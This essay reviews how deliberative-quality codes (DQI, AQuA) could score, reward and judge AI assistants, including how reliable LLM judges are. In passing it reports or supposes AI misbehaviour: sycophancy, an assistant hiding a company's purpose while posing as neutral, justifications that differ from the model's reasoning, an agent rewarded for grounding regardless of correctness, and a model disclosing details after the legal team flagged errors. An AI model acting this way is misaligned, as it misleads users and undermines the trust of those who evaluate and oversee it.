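Haas and colleagues call for tests designed to make imitation fail. The UAB Reporter (2026) describes several, based on an interview with Joshua May, a co-author of the paper and a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. One uses cases that models haven't seen, such as the paper's example of artificial insemination that results in a very odd family tree. Another varies both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to a spouse may be acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.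 May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested nine models adversarially on 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer. A judge model identified the type of argument in each response and generated the critical questions that argumentation theory associates with that type. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely those consequences are. Two judge models then scored whether the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

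Most of the defenses held up under these questions, which they should not have done if the models had only copied the surface of moral arguments. The judges found a failure in 18.2% of the defenses they scored, and two of the nine models accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. Weak defenses tended to contain more hedging, and the models usually qualified their claims rather than contradicting themselves. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis is wrong for this set of dilemmas. Their conclusion is reasonable but not decisive, because people also write down objections and replies, and a model could have learned to imitate those too.

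*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is also fairly optimistic. It revisits a major earlier evaluation and argues that recent papers have overstated the evidence that models reason badly about morality. It leaves open the philosophical question of how good performance relates to genuine competence.

Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning that eight models produced before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. They could not include GPT-5.4 because its reasoning was encrypted. Each model's justification used a different type of argument from its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. A model might, for example, weigh loyalty against honesty and then justify its verdict by saying who would be better off.

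This may be a sign of insincerity, and the DQI would miss it because it codes only what the speaker says to others. But the figure may overstate the problem. A single model classified all the arguments, and many arguments fit more than one type. For two of the models, the team had only the provider's summary of the reasoning. And someone who explains a decision in terms her listener will find easier to follow is not necessarily insincere.

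### What sincerity could mean for an assistant

A politician is sincere if she really wants what she says she wants. It is much less clear what an assistant wants, or whether it wants anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that current models lack moral competence in the strong sense that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. A useful definition of sincerity for assistants should therefore not require us to settle whether they have desires.

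An assistant could be defined as sincere if it states as true only what it would give as its best answer to a neutral question. A sycophantic assistant that accepts a user's false claim fails this test. A more demanding definition would also require the reasons an assistant gives to be the ones that led to its recommendation. The comparison of reasoning and justification is meant to check this, but it works only if developers give researchers access to the reasoning and the written reasoning accurately records how the model reached its answer.

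The idea of strategic communication is a reason to look at purposes as well. Suppose a bus company instructs an assistant to argue against free buses while posing as a neutral adviser. This would be insincere even if the assistant had no desires of its own, because the company is hiding its purpose from the user. Everything the assistant says about buses could still be true and well justified. A coder who sees only the reply could not detect the problem, because judging this kind of sincerity requires knowing the company's instructions.

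Sincerity also can't replace accuracy. In *The Trouble with Being Earnest*, Markovits (2006) argues that deliberative democrats' emphasis on sincerity makes it too easy to confuse whether a speaker is being truthful with whether her claims are true. An assistant that sounds candid could cause the same confusion. If it prefaces the false claim about alarms that spray water with "to be completely honest", some users may find the claim more credible.

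### Consistency as a substitute

Consistency is an attractive substitute for sincerity because people can observe it. Habermas thought that speakers show their sincerity by acting consistently with what they say, since they can't prove it by argument. For an assistant, the simplest test is to ask it the same question on behalf of different users. If it tells a landlord that rent control reduces housing supply and tells a tenant that it doesn't, it is not giving at least one of them its best answer.

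A second test is to change the wording. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three simulated jobs that involved a difficult choice. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for a legal review, but the chemicals could spread while it waits. The team wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran each combination 100 times.

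Rewording alone changed how often eight of the nine models chose a given action by more than 50 percentage points, at some level of severity in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points. The test used only three scenarios, each forcing a choice between two actions, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary conversations. But this instability casts doubt on the reasons a model gives. If it intervenes under one wording to protect a nearby school and waits under another, the danger to the school can't fully explain its choice, because the danger was the same both times.

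Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence of insincerity than consistent answers are of sincerity, because an assistant could tell every user the same falsehood, such as that smoke alarms put out fires. But some differences between answers are legitimate, since two users may need different pension advice if their circumstances differ.

Rewarding consistency could also make an assistant stubborn. In another of the scenarios, a customer asked about a financial company's data policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently disclosed the details, even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. Libert and colleagues warn that optimizing for their measures could push models toward rigid rule-following, and recommend using the measures for evaluation rather than as a reward signal. The same concern applies to training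 for political consistency. Deliberation requires speakers to change their minds when they hear a better argument, so a developer who tests for consistency should also test whether the assistant changes its answer when given a good reason.

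## Combining the codes into one score

The DQI gives a speech a separate code in each category, but reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer. Developers usually get it from a weighted sum. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the standard formula for the reward is

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is the answer's score on one criterion and each w is the weight of that criterion. If every weight is 1, the reward is just the raw total.

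There are two reasons to add the codes together. They might all be rough measures of one underlying quality, in which case adding them cancels out some of the error and the exact weights don't matter much. Or they might measure separate goods, like the subjects in a school exam. A total still makes sense then, but the weights express a judgment about how much respect is worth compared with justification, and that judgment can't be derived from correlations between the codes.

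### The sum in the 2003 test

Steenbergen and colleagues assumed that the categories would correlate, at least in principle, and used the Commons debate to check. They first dropped participation, constructive politics and appeals to group interests, because every speech had the same code on each. They also reduced the common-good codes to a yes-or-no variable. This left three components that applied to all 56 speeches: level of justification (0 to 3), common good (0 or 1) and respect toward groups (0 to 2).

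They then calculated polychoric correlations, which estimate how closely two traits are related when coders have scored each on a few ordered levels. Justification correlated with common good at 0.821, and respect toward groups correlated with each of the other two at 0.781. The average correlation was 0.794, which gives a standardized alpha (a measure of how consistently the codes rank the speeches) of 0.920. They therefore added the three codes, which produced scores from 1 to the maximum of 6, with a mean of 3.98. Statistically derived weights would have made little difference, because the three codes were almost equally related to their common factor.

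Speech length may have contributed to these correlations. The debate's main speakers averaged 5.48 on the three-part index, while everyone else averaged 2.94. Main speakers usually talk for longer, which makes it easier to score well on all three codes. The 2003 analysis did not adjust for length.

### One dimension or two

The other two respect categories did not apply to every speech, and only nine speeches had codes for all five components. In those nine, respect toward demands correlated negatively with each of the other four components, from −0.428 with justification to −0.832 with respect toward groups. Those four correlated with each other at 0.992 on average. Steenbergen and colleagues left respect toward demands out of the index for this debate. They suggested that Britain's competitive party system or the recent change of government might explain the negative correlations, and expected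 them to disappear across a wider range of debates.

Nine speeches are too few to establish either pattern. Recoding one or two of them could change the correlations substantially, and a figure of 0.992 is implausibly high for judgments this hard to make. The 2003 test therefore supports the claim that three components were correlated in one debate, but not the much stronger claim that the index measures one thing. Dropping a category that doesn't fit also changes what the score means. If respect toward demands is left out, for example, Bernard Jenkin's sarcasm about "man-free zones" doesn't lower his score.

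Later evidence is mixed. In *Discourse Quality Index* (2022), Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs report a reanalysis of 29 parliamentary debates in Switzerland, the United States and Germany. Sophisticated justification correlated with appeals to the common good at 0.61, and respect toward demands and counterarguments correlated with constructive politics at 0.39. But justification was almost unrelated to respect (0.08) or to constructive politics (−0.04). A factor analysis found two dimensions, one for reasons and the common good and one for respect and compromise. Public debates scored higher on the first and closed debates on the second. The negative relationship disappeared, as Steenbergen and colleagues had expected, but the positive one they had also expected did not appear.

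The codes from the Europolis discussions, by contrast, did form a single dimension. Gerber and colleagues recorded whether each participant had met each standard at least once during the discussion. They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each standard as an exam question of a certain difficulty and estimates each person's ability. People who justified their positions well also tended to listen respectfully and to mention the common good. But the "at least once" rule gives talkative participants more chances to meet every standard, so the single dimension may partly reflect how much people spoke.

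Whether the codes correlate therefore depends on who is speaking, where, and how researchers count. A developer would have to check whether a pattern found among MPs or citizens also holds for an assistant's replies.

### How AQuA calculates a score

AQuA takes its weights from data. Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, designed it for single comments in online political discussions, and it works in five steps:

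1. Trained coders score German comments on 20 indicators, each from 0 (clearly not present) to 3 (clearly present). Most of the 13,069 usable comments come from the Facebook pages of four news outlets. The indicators cover rationality, references to other people and their comments, civility, and storytelling.
2. For each indicator, the team trains one adapter, a small set of extra parameters that plugs into a language model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Each adapter learns to predict the coders' score for its indicator.
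3. Crowd workers without special training judge whether a comment enriches the discussion. Nine people judge each comment, and the majority decides. For 1,742 comments, the team has both these lay judgments and the experts' codes.
4. The weight of an indicator is the correlation between the experts' codes for it and the lay judgments.
5. To score a new comment, the system multiplies each adapter's prediction by its weight, adds up the results and rescales the sum to run from 0 to 5.

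If fₖ(x) is the prediction for indicator k on comment x, the formulas are

s(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w₂₀f₂₀(x)

AQuA(x) = 5 × (s(x) − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s_max is about 4.989, the sum for a comment that scores 3 on every indicator with a positive weight and 0 on the rest. Swapping the 3s and 0s gives s_min, about −1.669. The table shows some of the weights and how far the final score moves when an indicator goes from 0 to 3.

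| Indicator | Weight | Effect on the 0–5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | 0.395 | +0.89 |
| Justifies a statement | 0.290 | +0.65 |
| Refers to another user's personal characteristics | 0.211 | +0.48 |
| Is relevant to the topic | 0.209 | +0.47 |
| Expresses respect or thanks | 0.007 | +0.02 |
| Insults someone | −0.059 | −0.13 |
| States a subjective opinion | −0.111 | −0.25 |
| Uses sarcasm | −0.152 | −0.34 |

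Unlike the DQI, this method gives ordinary readers a say in what counts as a good comment. But a correlation also depends on how often something occurs, so a rare fault gets a small weight even if readers hate it. Only 70 of the 1,740 comments checked for insults contained any. A comment that gets a 3 for relevance, justification and proposing a solution, and a 0 for everything else, scores 3.27. Adding a clear insult lowers its score only to 3.14.

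Some of the weights are close to accidental because they depend on very few comments. Behrendt and colleagues call the large positive weight for personal references surprising, since theorists want people to discuss positions and not each other. But their frequency counts show that only one of the 178 comments coded for this indicator had a code above 0, and the crowd must have liked that comment. The small positive weight for discrimination (0.029) depends on eight comments. The adapters also vary in accuracy. Their weighted F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.78 but were only 0.37 for relevance and 0.48 for sarcasm, two of the indicators that matter most.

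The main validation test used 1,121 English comments on news articles, machine-translated into German, which other annotators had marked as constructive or not. When Behrendt and colleagues counted every comment with an AQuA score of at least 2.3 as constructive, they got an F1 score of 0.817. That score is encouraging but probably too high, because they chose the cut-off that worked best on these same comments.

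They also used five of the adapters to predict how toxic the comments were. The best one, for insults, reached a weighted F1 of 0.704. But 829 of the 1,043 comments with a toxicity label were not toxic at all, and a program that labeled every comment non-toxic would also get 0.704. The toxicity test therefore provides no evidence that the adapters work.

Finally, they scored the Europolis transcripts. The three highest-scoring contributions, at about 4.0, were developed arguments about migration. The three lowest were short questions, such as a participant asking whether the group was discussing quotas. These scored between 0.94 and 1.00, below the 1.25 that a comment with a 0 on all 20 indicators would get. AQuA deducts points for sincere questions, which the DQI would leave unscored, so an assistant that asks which bus routes the user has in mind would score lower than one whose reply gets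 a 0 on every indicator.

### How weights decide which reply wins

Suppose a user wants the city to make its buses free and her brother wants to keep the fares. Reply A supports free buses with two complete reasons, uses neutral language about the people and proposals involved, and calls the brother's worry about revenue exaggerated. Reply B mentions a reason without linking it to the demand. It praises bus passengers, the brother's proposal and his worry about revenue, then suggests free travel outside rush hour.

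| | Maximum | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Respect toward groups | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Respect toward demands | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Raw sum | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Sum with justification tripled | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Sum with justification quadrupled | 21 | 15 | 13 |

The raw sum favors B, 10 to 6. With a weight of w on justification, A scores 3w + 3 and B scores w + 9, so the same two replies tie when w is 3, and A wins when w is higher.

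Respect accounts for 7 of the 12 available points in the raw sum and justification for only 3. This is because respect is split into three categories, one of which has four levels, not because anyone decided it matters more than twice as much. AQuA, from the same research tradition, gives expressions of respect almost no weight. Putting all the categories on the same scale doesn't remove the imbalance. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) rescales each category to run from 1 to 4 and takes the average. B still scores higher by that method, 3.6 to 2.4, because three of the five categories here are about respect.

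Weights may matter less than this example suggests. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to behave safely, compared a fixed set of weights with weights a judge model wrote for each task. Safety scores differed by at most 3 points and usefulness scores by at most 1. But weights can change which of two answers ranks higher only when each answer scores better on a different criterion, as with A and B. The 29 parliamentary debates suggest that reasons and respect often vary independently.

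A sum also lets strength in one category make up for failure in another. Reply B earns 9 of its 10 points for tone and compromise but gives no complete reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes the same flaw in a reward that let an AI agent earn points for grounding its answer whether or not the answer was correct.

Bächtiger and colleagues discuss other ways to combine codes. If every quality is necessary, researchers can multiply the codes, so that a 0 anywhere makes the whole score 0. That would give 0 to reply A and to every speech in the 1998 debate, since none of them offered a compromise. They also try out a lexical scale, which works like the ordering in Scudder's listening index:

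- 0: no decent reason for the position
- 1: a decent reason, but no reference to what others have said
- 2: a decent reason and a reference to others' arguments
- 3: a sophisticated justification and a reference to others' arguments
- 4: a sophisticated justification and an explicitly respectful reference to others' arguments

Of the 180 Europolis participants, 28% reached the top level and 22% were at the bottom. On this scale, reply A gets a 3 and reply B gets a 0, whereas the raw sum ranked B above A. Compliments can't raise the score of a reply that gives no proper reason, which is attractive for a reward. But putting reasons first is also a value judgment, and a more drastic one than tripling a weight. For example, the mother who told the council meeting about her unheated home would get a 0.

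Item response theory offers a way to avoid setting the weights by hand. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that adding points gives the same reward to very different answers, as in the 12–12 tie above. Their method estimates an answer's underlying quality from the whole pattern of criteria it meets and misses. A small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four sets of tasks than one trained with a standard method. But the method assumes that every criterion reflects the same quality, which isn't true of the DQI if reasons and respect are separate dimensions.

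A raw sum also mishandles speeches that lack a code in some category, because it counts the missing code as a 0. The 2003 analysis avoided this by including only speeches with every relevant code, which shrank its samples to nine or ten. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* instead has its judge code every category for each relevant message, and give a 0 for counterarguments even if nobody has raised one. A message can then lose 3 points for not answering an objection that nobody made. Averaging only the categories that apply would be fairer.

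### How high is high enough

Even a good way of adding codes doesn't establish which totals are acceptable. John Dryzek made this point in a 2007 review, writing that the DQI "is just a comparative measure." It can rank one debate above another even if both are poor. AQuA has the same limitation. The AI groups that Flechtner tested averaged 2.939 and the human Europolis discussions 2.980. These scores are close, but they don't show whether either set of discussions was good.

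Bächtiger and Lindell agree that absolute standards are very hard to set, because someone would have to decide how many speeches need a sophisticated justification before a debate counts as reasoned. They propose using an outstanding real debate as a benchmark, and choose a Swiss parliamentary committee's discussion of a new constitutional article on languages in the 1990s. The committee met behind closed doors, party conflict was low, and members wanted a solution that every language group could accept. Independent coders had judged that four stretches of the discussion came close to the deliberative ideal.

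| Setting | Sophisticated justification | Appeal to the common good | Explicit respect for counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss committee, four best stretches | 68% | 31% | 39% |
| Swiss committee, whole debate | 53% | 22% | 26% |
| Parliamentary debates in four countries | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Europolis citizens | 10% | 16% | 16% |

The stretches the coders admired also score highest on the index, which is reassuring. But even in the best discussion that Bächtiger and Lindell could find, about a third of the contributions lacked a sophisticated justification and most showed no explicit respect for counterarguments. So a developer who demanded top codes in every reply would be asking for something that good human deliberators don't do, and would probably get a lot of formulaic praise.

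But one committee is a narrow basis for a standard, and Bächtiger and Lindell doubt that every setting should meet the same standard. Citizens at Europolis justified their positions less fully than politicians but were disrespectful in only 4% of contributions, compared with 24% in the parliamentary debates. An assistant doesn't lose patience and has no party to defend, so beating the parliamentary average on respect would be no great achievement. A better benchmark would be how people who do the assistant's job well, such as experienced advisers, answer the same questions.

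The lack of a threshold matters more for evaluation than for training. A developer deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know what score is good enough, while training only has to favor the better of several answers to the same prompt. But without a threshold, the developer has no way to know when to stop, and training will keep rewarding a third compliment or a fourth reason after the answer is already good.

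### Separate scores or a single number

Several political scientists think researchers should not combine the codes at all. Dennis Thompson argues that one number hides the particular strengths and weaknesses of a discussion. The five codes for replies A and B show what to improve in each, but the totals of 6 and 10 do not. Diana Mutz doubts that adding up good features predicts good outcomes, because human behaviour is rarely that simple. Bächtiger and John Parkinson go further and say that the time for "a grand, unified index" is over. In their view, the qualities that matter depend on what a discussion is for. Parliamentary debates need well-developed arguments, while respect may matter more in a meeting of citizens. Similarly, an assistant should probably give more weight to reasons in a policy memo and more to compromise when it helps two flatmates divide the rent.

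One reason to combine the codes is that small differences in several categories can be detectable only when summed. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, groups whose members had first talked through their views with a chatbot scored 0.23 points higher on the summed DQI than control groups. The difference was statistically significant for the total but not for any single category. Most of the gain came from small improvements in justification, respect toward counterarguments and constructive politics. The total can also be scored more consistently than most of its parts. In a sample of 89 messages, human and machine scores correlated at 0.70 for the total, higher than for any category except level of justification.

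A single score also makes it harder to report results selectively, if the developer fixes the formula in advance. With seven separate scores, a developer can advertise whichever one improved. Behrendt and colleagues defend AQuA as a compromise because it gives one number for tasks that need it and keeps the 20 predictions for anyone who wants to see how it was calculated.

For evaluation, a developer can publish both the separate codes and the total, and report whether the ranking of assistants stays the same under other reasonable weights. If the ranking changes, as with A and B, the total mostly reflects the developer's priorities.

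Training leaves less freedom, but it doesn't require one fixed formula. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a model on one group of related criteria at a time and choose the next group based on how well the model is doing. They argue that fixed weights are sensitive to arbitrary scoring choices and ignore how the criteria are related. A developer could alternate between training on reasons and training on respect in the same way. But the training time given to each would work much like a weight, so someone would still have to decide how much each matters.

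## How well language models apply the codes

A combined score is only as reliable as the codes that go into it. An imperfect language-model judge can still be useful, but it should agree with careful human coders about as well as they agree with each other.

### The human baseline

For the 1998 Commons debate, Steenbergen and colleagues got kappas of 0.615 for level of justification, 0.746 for respect toward groups, 0.844 for respect toward demands and 0.559 for respect toward counterarguments. Raw agreement was the same for demands and counterarguments, but chance agreement was much higher for counterarguments because both coders usually marked that category as inapplicable. Based on the published figures, two people who used each code as often as the coders did, but at random, would have agreed on about 76% of speeches for counterarguments and only about 31% for demands, where the codes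 varied more.

A low kappa can mean that the coders disagree, or that nearly everything in the sample belongs under the same code. Most research on machine coding has the same ambiguity.

### From trained classifiers to written instructions

The first attempts to automate the index used supervised machine learning, in which people code a sample of texts and a program learns to predict their codes. DelibAnalysis (2020), by Eleonore Fournier-Tombs and Giovanna Di Marzo Serugendo, did this for online political discussions. AQuA works the same way. But a new setting or a revised codebook usually needs a new hand-coded sample.

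A language model can work from written instructions instead. *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (2025) compares more than 50 automated measures, from word lists to GPT-4o, on 3,862 hand-coded comments about news videos. The gap between older and newer methods depended heavily on which quality they were measuring, and models of the same type also varied a lot. A good result for one model on one category is therefore weak evidence about other models or categories.

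In *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, Bosley (2025) used models from OpenAI and Google to code speeches on the whole DQI, with 0 to 50 coded speeches in the prompt as examples. The first examples helped a lot, but the benefit leveled off at around 25 to 50. Bosley concludes that the models are about as reliable as human coders.

An earlier version of the paper, Bosley (2024), tested a different set of models on about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress, using expert codes recovered from an archived website. The prompt contained the theory behind the index, the coding rules, the examples, the first 3,000 characters of the speech, and the opening lines of up to four preceding speeches. At their best, GPT-4o matched the experts' codes 64% of the time and DeepSeek Coder 2 matched them 68% of the time, with an average error of about half a code. The experiments cost roughly $500 in total,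 while Bosley estimates that an expert costs about $10 per speech.

However, the draft's benchmark for human performance is too easy. Bosley notes that an average error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 is a quarter of the largest possible error. The draft treats this as a reliability of 0.75 and compares it with the 0.7 to 0.8 that DQI studies typically report for Krippendorff's alpha. But alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, which this conversion doesn't do. Suppose the experts give half the speeches a 1 and the other half a 2. A program that gives every speech a 1 has an average error of 0.5, which converts to a reliability of 0.875, above the range for human coders. The draft therefore shows that the models' codes were usually close to the experts', but not how much better they were than always guessing the most common code.

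The models had trouble coding level of justification even here. With more examples, every model except GPT-4o made larger errors on it. The 3,000-character limit may have contributed, because an expert who read a whole speech could have counted a second complete justification that was missing from the model's input.

### Two trained coders who barely agreed

In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) tested whether models could replace one of two human coders. Liu and a trained collaborator separately coded 200 extracts, each 20 to 200 words long, from Commons debates on public safety. They coded for level of justification, respect toward groups and counterarguments (on a shortened scale from 0 to 2). Four models then scored each extract five times per category. Liu took the median of each model's five scores and then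 the median across the models.

Liu's main statistic is Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement without penalizing coders when most items get the same code. The thesis also reports weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

| Pair and statistic | Justification | Respect toward groups | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, AC1 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Two people, kappa | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
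| Models and lead coder, AC1 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Models and lead coder, kappa | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Models and second coder, AC1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Models and second coder, kappa | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The models agreed with the lead coder about as well as the second coder did, as measured by AC1, and the difference was within Liu's preset limit of 0.10 for all three categories. But kappa showed almost no agreement between the two human coders.

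Before the coding began, Liu registered kappa as the main statistic, with AC1 as a safeguard in case one code dominated. One code did dominate, so Liu switched to AC1. The switch makes sense for respect toward groups, where both human coders rated about nine in ten extracts as neutral. It is harder to defend for justification, where the two human coders reached a kappa of 0.12. One dominant code can't fully explain that figure, because the models and the second coder reached a kappa of 0.57 on the same 200 extracts. The two human coders must have disagreed about which extracts were well justified.

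Their disagreement about counterarguments was even larger. The lead coder gave the top code to 47.5% of extracts and the second coder to 1%. The lead coder counted any substantive engagement with an opposing view, including reframing it, while the second coder required an explicit rebuttal that named the view. Liu blames the codebook's wording rather than the models. That seems right, since no judge can match two people applying different rules. But when human coders agree so little, a model's passing the test for replacing one of them is only weak evidence that it codes well.

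The models' codes were consistently closer to the second coder's than to the first's. Liu suggests that this is because neither the models nor the second coder had written the codebook, so they had to rely on its text. But the prompt also told the models to choose the lower code when in doubt, and the second coder was the stricter of the two human coders. Liu's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

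### Six models and a parliament's committees

Shizgal and colleagues instead measured how well models agree with each other. They sampled 100 transcripts of committee meetings on bills in the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. Six models coded them: Claude Sonnet 5.5, one model specialized in Hebrew, and four other models with openly available weights. The transcripts average about 9,400 words and 365 turns, but the median turn is only 10 words long, so the team coded segments of up to 1,500 words rather than individual speeches. Each model scored every segment, and the team averaged the scores for each transcript.

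They also suspected that a codebook from 2003 might not suit these meetings, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write new ones. It based the "top-down" codebook on academic papers about deliberation and the "bottom-up" codebook on ten other committee transcripts. Google's Gemini Notebook drew on both to make a hybrid. The bottom-up codebook has three versions: one from prompting the model in English, one from prompting it in Hebrew, and one that the team merged and edited themselves.

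| Codebook | Agreement among the six models (alpha) | Correlation with the quality proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQI | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Hybrid | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Top-down | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Bottom-up, English | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Bottom-up, merged | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Bottom-up, Hebrew | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The models agreed least when they used the original DQI. Alpha was 0.08, barely above chance, for level of justification and 0.60 for respect toward groups, the most reliable category. The pattern was similar in the generated codebooks. In the top-down codebook, alpha was 0.20 for level of justification and 0.79 for "respect and civility". In the English bottom-up codebook, "procedural decorum", which covers whether people wait their turn, follow the rules and avoid shouting, reached 0.83.

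Shizgal and colleagues conclude that codebooks drawn from the data are more reliable without being less valid. But these bottom-up codebooks have no category for level of justification, which many theorists consider central to deliberation. Leaving out qualities that are hard to judge, as this one is, can make a codebook more reliable. The bottom-up codebooks did include at least one category that was hard to judge, "emotional regulation", which had an alpha of 0.15 in the English version. Language models also drafted all the new codebooks, which may have made them easier for other models to apply.

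### A proxy that a model scores

Agreement doesn't show that the codes measure the right thing, so Shizgal and colleagues compared them with a separate estimate of quality. Two readers judged whether each of 162 three-turn exchanges was good deliberation, which required both respect and a reasoned argument. They agreed well, with an alpha of 0.79. The team dropped the 14 exchanges on which the two readers disagreed and used the rest to choose and test a model that could make the same judgment. That model, GPT-6-luna, then judged all 36,341 exchanges in the transcripts. A meeting's proxy score is the share of its exchanges that the model judged good.

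All six codebooks ranked the meetings similarly to the proxy, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.66. This moderately supports the codebooks' validity, but the proxy is a weak standard.

GPT-6-luna matched the human judgments on 82% of 50 test exchanges. Of those exchanges, 36 were negative, so a program that called every exchange bad would have scored 72%. The test was also easier than the real task, because it left out the exchanges that had divided the annotators. (A more capable model would not necessarily have solved the problem. The team also tried GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6-luna did best in validation.)

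The proxy also shares some of the codebooks' assumptions. Its instructions and the DQI both include reasons and respect as criteria, so a correlation partly shows that similar instructions give similar results. Shizgal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favored the top-down codebook. The bottom-up codebooks may also have had an advantage, because the proxy gives a 0 to any exchange in which two of the three turns are fragments, even if the remaining turn makes a reasoned point. A noisy meeting will therefore score badly on both the proxy and procedural decorum, whatever the quality of its arguments.

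Finally, models produced both sets of scores. If models in general score formal language as good reasoning, the codes and the proxy will share that error, which will raise the correlation between them. A better test would have people rate whole meetings, and Shizgal and colleagues say that future work could benefit from a manual standard.

The correlations in the table also use the average of six models' scores. For the original DQI, the individual models' correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, so a developer who uses a single model as judge should expect a correlation below 0.59.

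### The rater checks in group chats

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, the Google DeepMind experiment with online group chats, includes the most detailed checks of a DQI judge. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, coded each of 10,486 messages three times. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then coded all the messages with the same instructions. The team also recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to code 108 of the messages. Three people coded each message, and the team took the majority view on whether it was relevant and the median for each category.

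For group averages of the total DQI score, the intraclass correlation between repeated runs was 0.95, and the Pearson correlation between the two models was 0.88. The Pearson correlation between Gemma and the human consensus was 0.70 on the 89 messages that were relevant according to both.

These three figures aren't directly comparable, although they appear to show a steady decline. An intraclass correlation counts it as disagreement when one judge scores consistently higher than another, which a Pearson correlation ignores. The two models' intraclass correlation was 0.79, so they ranked the groups more similarly than they scored them. The human comparison also used single messages, which are noisier than group averages. To make the results comparable, the table gives Pearson correlations for single messages throughout.

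| Category | Gemma, repeated runs | Gemma and Gemini | Gemma and people | Same code from Gemma and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 87% |
| Level of justification | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 61% |
| Content of justification | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 71% |
| Respect toward groups | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Respect toward demands | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 78% |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 43% |
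| Constructive politics | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 52% |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 15% |

Gemma's total scores agreed with those of human coders almost as closely as with Gemini's. This is a good result for a model given only written instructions, and it supports using the total to compare groups. Agreement with the human codes varied much more across individual categories. It was highest for level of justification, while scores for respect toward groups had almost no correlation with the human codes.

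### High agreement with almost no correlation

Gemma and the human consensus gave the same code for respect toward groups 73% of the time, but the correlation between their codes was only 0.05. Agreement can be high despite a low correlation when most messages deserve the same code.

Suppose two judges code 100 messages. Each gives 84 messages a 1 for neutral and 16 a 2 for explicit respect, choosing the 16 at random. Both will choose neutral for about 71 messages (0.84 × 0.84 × 100) and explicit respect for about 3 (0.16 × 0.16 × 100). They therefore agree on about 73 or 74 of the 100 messages, even though the correlation between their codes is zero.

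The DeepMind team explains the similar pattern between Gemma and Gemini in essentially the same way. Most messages received the same code for respect toward groups, which left little variation to correlate.

The low correlation still matters because the judge can't identify the messages that people consider respectful, which a developer needs it to do when comparing two replies. It may still estimate the average level of respect correctly, since most messages are neutral and it tends to rate them that way. With 89 messages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25, so the judge may be slightly better than it looks, though even 0.25 would be poor.

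It is also unclear whether Gemma is at fault. The paper reports agreement among the human raters on relevance (a kappa of 0.55) but not on the DQI categories. One participant suggested shorter work requirements for Medicaid recipients who are sick or injured. One rater might code this as respect for those people, and another as a neutral remark about policy because it contains no praise. If the raters often split this way, their median code is a poor standard for evaluating any judge.

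Gemma's total score exactly matched the human consensus for only 15% of messages, but the two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.70. A small difference in any of the seven categories can change the total, but both sets can still rank a fully argued message above "I'm against it".

### Short chats and long transcripts

Level of justification was the most reliable category in the chats but the least reliable in the original DQI coding of the committee meetings. Respect toward groups had the lowest correlation between the two models in the chats but the highest agreement of any DQI category in the Knesset transcripts.

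Part of the reason is probably how much each quality varied. Krippendorff's alpha is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If all the transcripts have similar scores, the disagreement expected by chance is small, and even minor differences between models bring alpha close to 0. Justification varies a lot in the chats, where some messages only state a position and others give full reasons. A committee meeting contains hundreds of turns, and averaging over them may leave most meetings with similar justification scores. Respect varies more between the meetings than in the chats. The chat participants were strangers in a moderated experiment and were mostly polite about the groups they discussed. Some Knesset meetings are calm, while in others members accuse each other of supporting terrorism, a difference that any model can easily detect.

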